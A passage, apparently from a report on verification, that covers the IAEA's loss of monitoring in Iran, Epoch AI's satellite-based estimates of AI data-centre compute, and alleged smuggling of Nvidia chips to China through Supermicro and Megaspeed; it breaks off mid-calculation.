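On 23 February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol, modified Code 3.1 and the deal's extra monitoring. Under a temporary arrangement, the IAEA's cameras kept recording, but Iran held the recordings and promised to hand them over if the United States lifted sanctions. The agency never received them. IAEA head Rafael Grossi went to Tehran to negotiate that November, but said in his *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors* that the talks had "proved inconclusive". In June 2022 Iran removed 27 of the agency's cameras.

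Albright, Burkhard and Stricker had already warned in *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (2021) that inspectors were less able to detect Iran moving equipment or material to undeclared sites. Inspectors had lost continuity of knowledge, the unbroken record of where things are and whether anyone has disturbed them.

Inspectors can sometimes repair such a gap. If a seal on a cylinder of uranium breaks, they can weigh the cylinder, measure its contents and apply a new seal. They can't do this for centrifuge parts made while nobody was watching, because they don't know how many there should be. If Iran declares 1,000 new rotors and shows inspectors all of them, they can count the rotors but can't tell whether Iran made another 500.

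Inspectors still visited the enrichment plants, and in January 2023 they arrived at Fordow unannounced. They found that Iran had changed how two cascades were connected "without informing the Agency in advance", according to an IAEA report quoted by the International Crisis Group. The head of Iran's nuclear organisation called the report "incorrect". Swipe samples from the plant then revealed particles enriched to 83.7%, which Iran attributed to brief fluctuations in the process. The inspectors checked this explanation against Iran's stock and found no store of uranium enriched above 60%.

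The IAEA therefore lost its view of Iran's programme in two stages:

| | 2016 to February 2021 | February 2021 to June 2025 | Since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium mills | Monitored | No monitoring | No monitoring |
| Centrifuge workshops | Monitored | Some cameras, but no access to recordings | No monitoring |
| Enrichment plants and their uranium | Frequent inspections | Frequent inspections | No inspections |
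| Undeclared places | Access under the Additional Protocol | No access under the protocol | No access under the protocol |

### The uranium enriched to 60%

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement because it had not cooperated over undeclared material and activities at several sites. The same day, Iran declared a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day. The United States attacked Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June, and the war ended two days later. The IAEA had withdrawn all its inspectors by the end of the month.

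The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a report to the board dated 4 June, estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60% when the attacks began. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of it. The agency based its estimates partly on how the plants had run in the past. Converting the stock into significant quantities takes two steps:

**440.9 kg × 0.60 = 264.5 kg of uranium-235**

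**264.5 kg ÷ 25 kg = 10.6 significant quantities**

The verified part alone comes to 10.4 significant quantities. Grossi has said the stock could be enough for up to ten bombs if Iran decided to build them, according to WDEF's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*. Iran also had 184.1 kg of uranium enriched to up to 20%, which adds at most 1.5 significant quantities, and about 8.4 tonnes of low-enriched uranium.

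Enriching the whole 60% stock to 90%, with 30% uranium-235 left in the waste, would take about 430 units of separative work and yield about eight significant quantities. That is 54 units per significant quantity, one-hundredth of the work needed when starting from natural uranium.

This stock undermines the reasoning behind the 2015 monitoring. A country that already has uranium enriched to 60% could make material for a bomb with a small centrifuge plant, without a secret mine, mill or conversion plant. Since 2021 the IAEA has not known how many centrifuges Iran has.

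The stock is also small enough for a few lorries to carry. As uranium hexafluoride it weighs about 650 kg, and the solid has a volume of about 130 litres, though it takes up more room in its cylinders. The IAEA aims to detect a missing significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within one month. It had already told Iran in July 2025 that a check was overdue.

### The bombed sites from above

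The IAEA (2025) told its board that it had used commercial satellite images to judge the condition of the plants during the June 2025 attacks. Such images can show damage to surface buildings fairly well. At Fordow they showed holes in the ridge where American bombs had entered, but the centrifuges were some 80–100 m below. Grossi expected very significant damage because centrifuges are extremely sensitive to vibration. His inference is sound, but no inspector has been inside to check it.

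The Institute for Science and International Security estimated that the attacks had knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan, and left "no identifiable route" to weapon-grade uranium at those plants, according to Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025). The estimate does not cover machines Iran may have stored elsewhere.

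The uranium is even harder to trace. Shortly before the American attack, satellite images showed a line of lorries outside Fordow. Nobody has published evidence of what they were carrying, and they may only have been bringing earth to block the entrances.

Iran stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60% in a tunnel complex at Isfahan. By early February 2026, it had covered at least two of the entrances with soil. The soil may have been meant to protect the tunnels, but it also works as a crude seal, because anyone removing cylinders through those entrances would have to dig first, and a satellite could see the digging. The seal does not help establish what left the tunnels before the soil was added.

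The IAEA told Iran on 6 February that it had seen "regular vehicular activity" around the entrance to the complex, and asked to check the uranium as soon as possible. Iran replied the same day that normal safeguards were untenable in the circumstances. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), published three weeks later, adds that satellite images had also shown activity at Natanz and Fordow. The agency said it could not confirm what the activity was for without going there.

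In March Grossi said the agency believed a significant amount of the most highly enriched uranium was in the Isfahan tunnels. By July, images showed little movement at Natanz, Isfahan or Fordow, according to Ynet's *Iran's 'insurance policy'?* (2026). This makes a large recent removal less likely, although satellites could have missed a few lorries, as at Kangson.

Satellite images can do little when analysts don't know where to look, as with Iran's fourth enrichment plant. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* places the plant inside the Isfahan tunnels, and diplomats have said the same. The IAEA still does not know its exact location, whether it contains nuclear material or whether it has ever run. Modified Code 3.1 would have required Iran to send the IAEA the design when it decided to build the plant.

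### The tunnels near Natanz

Iran has dug a large complex about a mile south of Natanz, under a peak that analysts call Pickaxe Mountain. Iran describes it as a centrifuge factory. Western intelligence agencies suspect that it will also contain an undeclared enrichment plant, according to FDD's *Iran Continues Work at Key Nuclear Site, Violating U.S.-Iran Agreement* (2026), a briefing from a Washington think tank that opposed the 2015 nuclear deal. The complex is deeper than Fordow, and bombs may not be able to reach it.

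In September 2025 a reporter asked Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, about the construction. He answered that satellite images could not show what was happening there and that IAEA inspectors should go and look. CSIS, which recounts the exchange, agreed that images alone could not establish the site's purpose, but pointed out that Iran's government was keeping the inspectors out.

*New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (Bermudez, 2026) found more construction at the mountain in 2026 than in any earlier year. The study covered six years of images, the latest from 9 August, according to CP24's *Surge in construction at suspected Iran nuclear site* (2026). The images are good evidence that Iran considers the site important, but a centrifuge factory and an enrichment plant would need much the same tunnels. An enrichment plant may not stand out even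 once it is running, as at Yongbyon.

Israeli intelligence believes that Iran moved thousands of centrifuges into Pickaxe Mountain in autumn 2025. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Moved Nuclear Centrifuges into Pickaxe Mountain, Israeli Intelligence Says* (2026) repeats this from the Wall Street Journal, which cited Israeli and American officials. Israel had been right about Turquzabad, but by the July 2026 report it had fought two wars over Iran's nuclear programme and had an interest in the worst interpretation. A satellite image of a covered lorry at a tunnel entrance would not show whether it was carrying centrifuges or cement. American forces had not struck the mountain by September, according to TWZ's *Work At Underground Test Site A New Indicator Of Possible Strikes*.

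*A New UGF Near Isfahan* (Lair, 2026) used daily satellite images to follow excavation that began north of Isfahan in January 2026. The site will have five entrances and tunnels perhaps 150–200 m below the surface. Lair thinks it is probably a missile base rather than a nuclear site, because the entrances and location resemble those of other Iranian missile bases, but is waiting to see whether Iran adds the garages and missile checkout buildings that such bases usually have. The Jerusalem Post's *Satellite images show fast construction of underground Iran facility*, apparently about the same site, reported on 26 November that researchers had not ruled out a nuclear connection.

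### The 2026 war and the missing account

Inspectors had regained some access between the two wars. In September 2025, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on how inspections could resume. Iran formally ended that agreement on 20 November, after the IAEA's board passed a new resolution, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. By late February 2026, inspectors had nevertheless visited 12 of the 13 declared facilities that had not been bombed, but none of the bombed plants. The one unbombed facility they had not visited was a power station in early construction.

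On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and the IAEA stopped its inspections. The agency used satellite images to confirm damage to the entrance buildings at Natanz, to a structure about 350 m from the civilian power reactor at Bushehr, and to the heavy water plant at Khondab. In early June inspectors returned to Bushehr, the only facility they had been able to visit since the new attacks.

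Washington and Tehran reached an interim agreement in June that called on Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium (AP, *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war*, 2026). Grossi indicated that inspectors would visit the enrichment sites, but Tehran said this could happen only after a final deal (AP, *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites*, 2026).

Inspectors could monitor Iran's dilution of uranium fairly easily by weighing each cylinder, measuring its enrichment and following the contents into the blending equipment. Establishing that Iran had presented all of its stock would be harder. Suppose Iran presented 400 kg and said that bombs had destroyed the other 40.9 kg. The missing uranium would contain about 24.5 kg of uranium-235, almost exactly one significant quantity. Inspectors would have to look for it in collapsed tunnels and damaged pipework, where measurements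 would be much less accurate than for a sealed cylinder.

Cylinders with intact IAEA seals would help a great deal, because inspectors could match them to prewar records. Former officials told Furlong, in *Veterans Of Iran Talks Say Verification Will Be 'Heavy Slog'*, that success would depend on the scale of the inspections and how much access Iran allowed. Even if inspectors accounted for all the uranium, the number of centrifuges would remain uncertain.

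The IAEA's latest report, dated 13 November 2026, shows almost no progress. Inspectors have still not returned to any of the bombed plants, and the agency is "increasingly concerned" about the uninspected plant at Isfahan, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The agency again asked Iran to account for its highly enriched uranium, which no inspector had checked for 17 months. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reported that the agency also urged Iran to take "incremental steps" towards access. Six days after the report's date, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" at a meeting of the agency's board, according to Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*.

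## Measuring AI data centres from satellite images

A large AI data centre is harder to disguise than a centrifuge plant, which uses so little electricity that it can pass for an ordinary factory. The data centre's chips turn tens or hundreds of megawatts of electricity into heat that the operator has to remove. One building at Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, has outdoor equipment to remove more than 200 MW of heat, compared with the 20 MW that North Korea's small reactor gives off. The cooling fans are visible in satellite images.

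Epoch AI, a non-profit research group, uses satellite images to estimate how much computing the largest AI data centres can do. It counts buildings as one data centre if they are close together, usually within 10 km, and share an operator or chip owner. Its public database, announced in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), began with 13 American sites, which held about 15% of the AI computing capacity delivered to customers worldwide. By September 2026 the database covered 86 sites and an estimated 44% of delivered capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

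Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the share at 46% on 3 December 2026, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. To calculate it, Epoch infers the capacity at the sites in its database and estimates the world total from its own figures on chip sales. The database mostly leaves out data centres that opened before 2024 and misses many below 100 MW.

### Finding and recognising a site

Epoch's researchers learn of most sites in the database from company announcements, news stories or social media posts. The New York Times, for example, alerted them to Amazon data centres in Mississippi. They searched images of Madison County, found a large area of freshly cleared land with buildings on it, and recognised the design from an Amazon data centre in Indiana. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data centre in Ohio, they came across two more sites, belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

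From above, a data hall is a big box with a flat, pale roof, much like a warehouse. Epoch AI tells the two apart by looking for three features together:

- cooling equipment on the roof or around the building, usually rectangular units with fans on top
- backup generators, which are plain rectangular units in a row beside the building, sometimes with visible exhaust stacks
- an electrical substation nearby, which in the United States usually looks like a grey slab covered in boxes and cables

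A warehouse is more likely than a data centre to have lorries and loading bays along its sides. Data centre features vary between countries, and in China and the UAE the substation is often indoors.

Epoch uses free Sentinel-2 images to determine when land was cleared and when a roof was added, and buys images with 30 cm resolution to count the cooling fans.

Local permits provide much of the information that satellite images don't show. Diesel generators pollute the air, so American data centres normally need an air-quality permit, and the application may list the generators, the planned buildings and the owner. Operators often install enough generators to run the whole site, so the generators' combined capacity gives a second estimate of the site's power. This method is becoming less reliable because some of the largest AI data centres have much less backup capacity than they would need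 to run the whole site.

### From fans to chips

Epoch starts with cooling because it is a good clue to power, researcher Jean-Stanislas Denain explained in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Power can then be related to computing and cost. The group compared the specifications of hundreds of cooling units to work out how much heat each can remove. It found that this capacity depends closely on the type of unit, the number and diameter of its fans, and its floor space.

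The next step is to estimate IT power, which is the most electricity the computing equipment can draw:

**IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead**

The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as power supplies and lighting. Multiplying IT power by a second factor, the peak power usage effectiveness, gives the power of the whole facility. Epoch AI normally sets this factor at 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else.

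Dividing IT power by the power needed to run one chip gives the number of chips:

**number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)**

The server overhead covers the processors, memory and networking that share a server with the AI chips, and the IT overhead covers computing equipment outside those servers. For one of Nvidia's recent systems, multiplying the two gives 1.74, so a chip rated at 1,000 W needs about 1,740 W of IT power.

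Finally, the researchers convert the chips into H100-equivalents. They use speed at 8-bit precision, which they believe most of the largest training runs now use. An H100 can do 1.979 × 10^15 such operations a second:

**H100-equivalents = number of chips × operations per second per chip ÷ (1.979 × 10^15)**

Suppose a building has 50 cooling units that can each remove 2.2 MW of heat, or 110 MW in total. With a cooling overhead of 1.1, its IT power is 100 MW. If the chips are rated at 1,000 W, the building can power about 57,500 of them. If each is as fast as 2.3 H100s, the building has about 132,000 H100-equivalents.

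Epoch usually guesses the type of chip from the owner's purchases, assuming that chips go into service about three months after they are sold. For a Microsoft site that opened by the second quarter of 2025, the guess is Nvidia's B200. When a company has disclosed how many chips it installed, the researchers can calculate the power from the chips instead, which they trust more than calculating it from cooling.

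### Seven cooling towers in Omaha

Google's Omaha site is an unusually good place to check the first step. An image of one building shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 m across. Epoch's model estimates their combined cooling capacity at 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW per tower.

A permit document states how much water the towers can handle: 144,480 gallons a minute. The industry's rule of thumb is that 3 gallons a minute correspond to one "cooling tower ton", which is 4,396 W of heat:

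**144,480 ÷ 3 = 48,160 tons**

**48,160 × 4,396 W = 211.7 MW**

The two results differ by less than 1%. The rule of thumb assumes that the water cools by 10 °F (5.6 °C) as it passes through the tower. If it cooled by only half as much, the same flow would carry away half the heat. Real towers run under varying conditions, and product specifications suggest that true capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's figure.

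The permit supports the figure for cooling, but cooling capacity is not the same as IT power. Even if the cooling overhead were as high as 1.2, 210.5 MW of cooling would imply about 175 MW of IT power. Epoch AI's database entry for the site, *Google Omaha*, lists only 79 MW per building. Spare towers in case one breaks down and a margin for hot days could account for much of the difference. Someone who counted the fans correctly but relied on the formula alone would overestimate this building's computing capacity by a factor of more than two.

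### How accurate the estimates are

Epoch AI's cooling model gave between 77% and 118% of the reference figure where one was available, such as an estimate based on the number of chips. The model is probably less accurate than this range suggests, because the researchers had adjusted it using the same reference data. A further analysis suggests that 80% of IT power estimates will be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which means between about 71 and 140 MW if the true value is 100 MW.

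Mistaking one kind of cooling for another can cause a much bigger error. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers like those in Omaha, and estimated 1.5 GW. They realised that this was unrealistic for a building of that size, and later learned what the equipment was. It would have been much harder for them to notice an error of 50%.

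The method doesn't work at all on Amazon's standard data centres, which have no obvious fans outside. One of these buildings can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips, Amazon's own AI processors. Epoch expects this design to become less practical as companies pack more power into each building.

Estimates are more reliable when several kinds of evidence agree. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, the researchers had six estimates of the power used by each building, some from company reports and others from their own cooling and chip models. These ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and they settled on 147 MW. The highest estimate was 37% above the lowest, even though the site is one of the best documented in the world.

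### Company claims at Ajman and Memphis

Images can also be used to check what a company has said about a site. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* did this for two data centres. Its author had also worked on Epoch's database.

Khazna, a company in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), announced on 15 October 2024 that it had broken ground on a 100 MW data centre in Ajman. A Sentinel-2 image from the day before shows the outline of the site and disturbed earth, so the announcement was accurate. On 21 April 2025 the company said that the "steel structures" were complete. But an image from 3 April shows that builders had not yet finished the foundations.

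That image alone leaves an 18-day gap in which work could have continued. The later images make the company's claim much harder to believe. In late May and early June, builders still appeared to be laying concrete slabs, and the metal framework was only nearing completion around 22 August. According to the study, however, Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures".

The company's schedule also slipped. It first said the data centre would be operational by the third quarter of 2025, but by April it expected to finish the "initial project phase" in December 2026. Data centres usually take 18 to 30 months from concept to opening, so the second date was more realistic. Workers were still installing the roof in November 2025.

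xAI's permits allowed 15 temporary gas turbines at its Colossus data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, but photographs from the spring of 2025 showed 35. The photographs were taken from a specially commissioned aeroplane flight, although the Federation of American Scientists argues that a satellite could have shown the same thing. After complaints from the public, xAI began removing the extra turbines. It received approval for 15 permanent ones in July, and a satellite image from 19 October shows 12.

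At Colossus, analysts could also estimate power capacity by comparing substations. The local utility had published a planned capacity of 150 MW for one new substation. Another substation on the site is about the same size, so it probably supplies about as much. The utility later supported this estimate, saying that xAI was already receiving 150 MW and had asked for another 150 MW, for a total of 300 MW. Estimates from the cooling equipment ranged much more widely, from about 200 to 500 MW.

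Satellite images work well for checking rules or claims about turbines and steel frames because these objects stand in the open. An image that shows 35 turbines is enough to establish that there are more than 15. A limit on computing would be harder to check because analysts would have to infer the chips from the visible fans through a series of assumptions.

### Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia

In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (November 2026), Cottier and Bye applied Epoch's method to one of China's largest AI data centres. Huawei, the country's biggest developer of AI chips, is building it in three zones near the city of Hohhot. Land clearing began in October 2023, after an official ceremony.

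The researchers first had to separate the AI buildings from the rest. They judged that the west and south zones had enough cooling for AI chips, while the north zone did not. Huawei's documents also describe servers on the campus that are designed mainly for training and running large models.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, the site's database entry, follows the buildings one by one:

| Building judged to be operating | Date | Total IT power | Total H100-equivalents |
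|---|---|---|---|
| Building 1 | June 2025 | 42 MW | 19,000 |
| Building 4 | May 2026 | 87 MW | 41,000 |
| Building 5 | August 2026 | 170 MW | 81,000 |

A finished building may still be empty, so the researchers looked for moving fans. Many satellites record red, green and blue light a fraction of a second apart, so a spinning fan leaves smears of colour in the image. In March 2026 they also saw what appeared to be water vapour above Building 1 but none above Building 4, where a crane was still standing. By May, Building 4's fans showed coloured smears, and cars were parked in front of the building.

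These signs show that some of the cooling is running, but not how many chips are inside. To estimate that, Epoch used a report that about 76% of the racks (the cabinets that hold servers) in the surrounding district were in use. It applied the same percentage to Huawei's buildings, which may be fuller or emptier than their neighbours.

The resulting estimate for Horinger, 81,000 H100-equivalents, is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest AI data centre in the world. That implies about 1.2 million H100-equivalents at Colossus 2. Ordinary errors can't explain a gap this large. Even if the Horinger estimate were too low by a factor of 1.4 and the Colossus 2 estimate too high by the same factor, Horinger would have only about 14% of Colossus 2's capacity.

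Epoch's forecast that Horinger will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028 is less certain. It is based on how long previous buildings took and on Huawei's plans for new chips. One report suggests the campus could eventually have up to 50 buildings, but in August only one new building was under construction.

### What thermal images add

A thermal image can show more directly than smears on a fan whether a data centre is running. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) describes 3.5 m resolution images that distinguish working cooling units and substations from idle ones. The British company, which sells the images to investors, says they can reveal a site's start-up days or weeks before its owner announces it. SatVu launched its second satellite in March 2026.

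SatVu's public demonstration is an image of a data centre in Rockdale, Texas. The company says the heat from rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards shows which parts of the site are active or dormant. But *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* reports that the building contains Bitcoin-mining machines, not AI chips. Both kinds of machine turn electricity into heat, so an analyst could not be sure from the heat alone which kind was inside.

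Thermal images would probably work best alongside sharp optical ones. In a thermal image with 3.5 m resolution, a large fan is less than two pixels wide, so analysts would count the cooling units in an optical image and use the thermal one to see which are warm. Repeated images could show that a new building is starting up, or that half of a supposedly full site is idle.

Turning the temperatures into megawatts would be difficult. Evaporative towers release much of their heat as water vapour, so they can remove a lot of heat without getting very warm. Wind and weather also affect the readings. Cloud blocks thermal infrared as it blocks visible light, although SatVu advertises monitoring "regardless of weather".

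### Measuring known sites and finding unknown ones

All of these estimates depended on knowing where to look. The Federation of American Scientists considers optical images poorly suited to finding unknown data centres, since even a very large one may look too generic to stand out. In its study, the federation describes automated detection as mainly conceptual for now.

A search for AI data centres has to reject many ordinary buildings. Suppose a country has 100,000 large industrial buildings, 50 of which are AI data centres. A computer program that correctly flags 95% of the data centres and wrongly flags 1% of the other buildings would pick out about 48 data centres and 1,000 other buildings, so only about one flag in 22 would be right. Analysts could check the flagged buildings in sharper images, but this would not reveal the two or three data centres that the program missed.

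Buying sharp images of everything is impractical. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, so covering 10,000 square kilometres once would cost at least $150,000. Free images are too coarse to show the fans.

Smaller sites are even harder to detect because they can fit into existing buildings. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calculates that 5,000 H100s need only about 6 MW, roughly the demand of 5,500 American homes. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) called infrared images particularly promising for finding concealed data centres. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) is more cautious and expects satellite images to help especially when combined with inspections of suspect sites.

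Epoch's success in the United States may also be a poor guide to other countries. Many American local governments publish permits online, journalists report on new sites, and companies advertise them to investors. In a more secretive country, analysts would have fewer clues about where to look and fewer documents to check their estimates against.

### The objection from Heim and Pilz

In late 2024 the compute-governance researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images were of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power. According to the Federation of American Scientists, they reasoned that images don't readily show how many chips a data centre has, what type they are or how much power they consume. In its study, the federation accepts that images cannot show indoor hardware, but argues that they are still valuable for independently checking construction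 and visible equipment, and for making broad estimates of capacity.

Epoch's work has since answered part of the objection. Its researchers can estimate the power a large site is *able* to use, often to within a factor of 1.4. But a chiller looks much the same whether its fans are turning slowly or at full speed, so Heim and Pilz are still right about actual consumption. They are also right about the chips. In the entry for Google Omaha, every building has the same IT power, yet the estimates of computing capacity differ enormously:

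| Omaha building | Start of operation | IT power | H100-equivalents added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 79 MW | 40,000 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 79 MW | 48,000 |
| 3 | June 2026 (estimate) | 79 MW | 111,000 |
| 4 | January 2028 (forecast) | 79 MW | 304,000 |
| 5 | July 2028 (forecast) | 79 MW | 401,000 |

The differences come from the chips Epoch assumes Google will have available when each building opens. If Google replaced the chips in Building 1 with newer ones, the building could gain a great deal of computing capacity without any change visible to a satellite.

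A rule based on power would become looser every year, because the largest sites are getting more computing from each watt. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since 2024, while the record for power has doubled every ten. Capacity has therefore grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year and power by about 2.3, so computing per watt at the record sites has risen by a factor of about 1.4 a year.

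Satellite images also don't show who is using the chips or what for. AI companies rent much of their capacity from cloud companies such as Amazon and Oracle, and often keep the arrangements secret. Epoch lists Google DeepMind as the user of the Omaha site but marks this as speculative.

The uncertainty over chip type matters most where export controls apply. Epoch's estimate for Horinger assumes that Huawei filled the buildings with its own Ascend chips, which is reasonable because Huawei makes them. If the same 170 MW supplied Nvidia B200s, the worked example's figures would give about 225,000 H100-equivalents, nearly three times Epoch's estimate. Investigators need evidence from the supply chain or from inside the building to find out whether a Chinese data centre contains smuggled Nvidia chips.

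## AI chips smuggled to China and what trade records reveal

The US export controls are a test of how well anyone can track AI chips. Sellers record each sale, server makers give each machine a serial number, and customs offices log shipments. Despite these records, smugglers have probably brought hundreds of thousands of restricted Nvidia chips into China.

### Where the trail breaks

Nvidia's chips usually go first to a server maker such as Supermicro, which sells the finished servers either directly to large customers or to distributors who supply smaller resellers. The last buyer may be a cloud company that rents the chips out.

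Even at the first sale, the invoice may name a different country from the delivery address. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026), a commentary on the company's filings, notes that Nvidia billed 18% of its revenue in fiscal 2025, or $23.7 billion, to customers in Singapore, but less than 2% of its revenue was for goods shipped there. Nvidia explained that customers used Singapore to centralise their invoices.

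The next gap in the records comes when the first buyer resells the servers, because the government may know only the first owner. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed that the Commerce Department require notice of every export, re-export and change of ownership.

Customs forms can also be false. In June 2026 Malaysian officers seized 72 servers at Kuala Lumpur airport that the shipper had declared as "computer components", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). Another shipment, worth $12.2 million, was labelled as electric components (Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026)). If officers had missed them, both shipments would have entered the export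 statistics under the wrong heading.

### Dummy servers in a warehouse

In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three men with diverting an American company's servers to China. Fortune (2026) identified the company as Supermicro, which prosecutors have not accused of wrongdoing. The defendants were Supermicro's co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, a manager in its Taiwan office and an outside broker.

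In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, posing as their end user. The company then allegedly had many of them repacked in unmarked boxes and sent to China, including at least $510 million worth between late April and mid-May 2025.

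Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) converts the $2.5 billion into about 141,000 H100-equivalents. At the same ratio, the servers that left in those few weeks held about 29,000, more than a third of the capacity Epoch estimates for Huawei's Horinger data centre.

Supermicro's compliance staff audited the purchases in August 2025. Prosecutors say the defendants had set out thousands of non-working replicas for such inspections, and later relabelled some of them for a visit by the Commerce Department. An inspector who counts boxes and reads serial numbers checks only the labels. At Rokkasho, radiation detectors confirm that a passing object is a fuel assembly. The equivalent test for a server is to switch it on, and in a warehouse full of replicas, testing one or two machines would have been enough to reveal that they were fake.

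These are allegations. Liaw pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial, the manager is a fugitive, and the broker signed a plea agreement in September (Farrell, 2026, *DOJ links Megaspeed to multibillion-dollar Nvidia-chip smuggling scheme*).

In May 2025, around the time of the alleged $510 million rush, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". He pointed out that one of the company's newest systems weighed nearly two tonnes. A system that heavy can't be carried by hand, but the Supermicro servers allegedly travelled as ordinary freight.

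Huang gave the Senate Banking Committee a different answer on 3 December 2026: "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). He maintained that Nvidia had obeyed the export rules and had never knowingly diverted chips. He said the smuggling happened further down the chain, with "our customers' customers' customer" (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026).

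### Fifty thousand chips missing at Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company founded in 2023, became an approved Nvidia partner within four days of its founding and grew into Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to Free Malaysia Today (2026). Bloomberg, as quoted by Epoch, reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025. Nvidia had catalogued servers at Megaspeed's sites equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs.

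The material balance equation from nuclear accounting works here too. If Megaspeed started with nothing and declared no onward shipments:

**0 + 136,000 received − 0 shipped − 86,000 found = 50,000 unaccounted for**

Inspectors can count chips exactly, which they can't do with dissolved plutonium, so measurement error should not explain why Nvidia counted fewer chips than expected. The innocent explanations are that Nvidia missed a site, that it counted before the last deliveries, or that many chips were still in their boxes.

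Huang told the Senate that servers often stay boxed for weeks or months before anyone sets them up. Nvidia had tried to inspect Megaspeed's shipments, but "they didn't want us to look at all the boxes". Nvidia's general counsel then put Megaspeed on a no-sale list. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips and was still investigating.

The American government had been suspicious for longer. According to the *JOINT STATEMENT FROM DEPARTMENT OF COMMERCE AND DEPARTMENT OF JUSTICE* (2026), Commerce opened its inquiry in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. The following month, American agents and Singaporean officers visited Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

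In November 2026, Free Malaysia Today carried a Bloomberg report that two Chinese firms had installed Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Megaspeed's founder. If the report is right, investigators would need the chips' serial numbers to show whether they came from the missing 50,000.

On 8 December prosecutors connected Megaspeed to the Supermicro case. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) announced charges against a Chinese executive, Shuwei Shao. According to Scribner's *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme* (2026), prosecutors allege that Shao financed server purchases for Megaspeed and used front companies to hide who the orders were for. Farrell adds that Liaw allegedly had more than 1,000 servers bought through a Japanese front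 company and shipped to Megaspeed. Megaspeed's founder has not been charged.

Megaspeed has announced an audit of its restricted GPUs, according to *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* in Tom's Hardware. The audit's value will depend on whether outsiders choose which machines to examine.

### Estimating what nobody caught

Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Publicly alleged cases alone add up to nearly 300,000, about a quarter of what China bought legally or made itself. Smuggled chips would make up about a fifth of China's AI computing capacity at the low end of the estimate, a third at the median and more than half at the high end. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which US rules generally allow.

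A smuggled chip has to leave a legitimate supply chain and then reach a buyer in China. Epoch therefore estimates the total twice, once from diversion and once from resale. For each estimate, it runs a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picks a random value for every uncertain input, calculates a total, and repeats this many times. The spread of the totals gives the range.

Epoch's diversion estimate starts from 12 cases in indictments and news reports. Supermicro and Megaspeed account for almost 90% of the computing capacity in those cases. Epoch assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion in Supermicro servers reached China, and that anywhere from none to all of Megaspeed's missing chips did. It also discounts all the allegations by about 20%, since some may be false or exaggerated.

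With the middle value for each assumption, and about 30,000 H100-equivalents for the ten smaller cases, the calculation is roughly:
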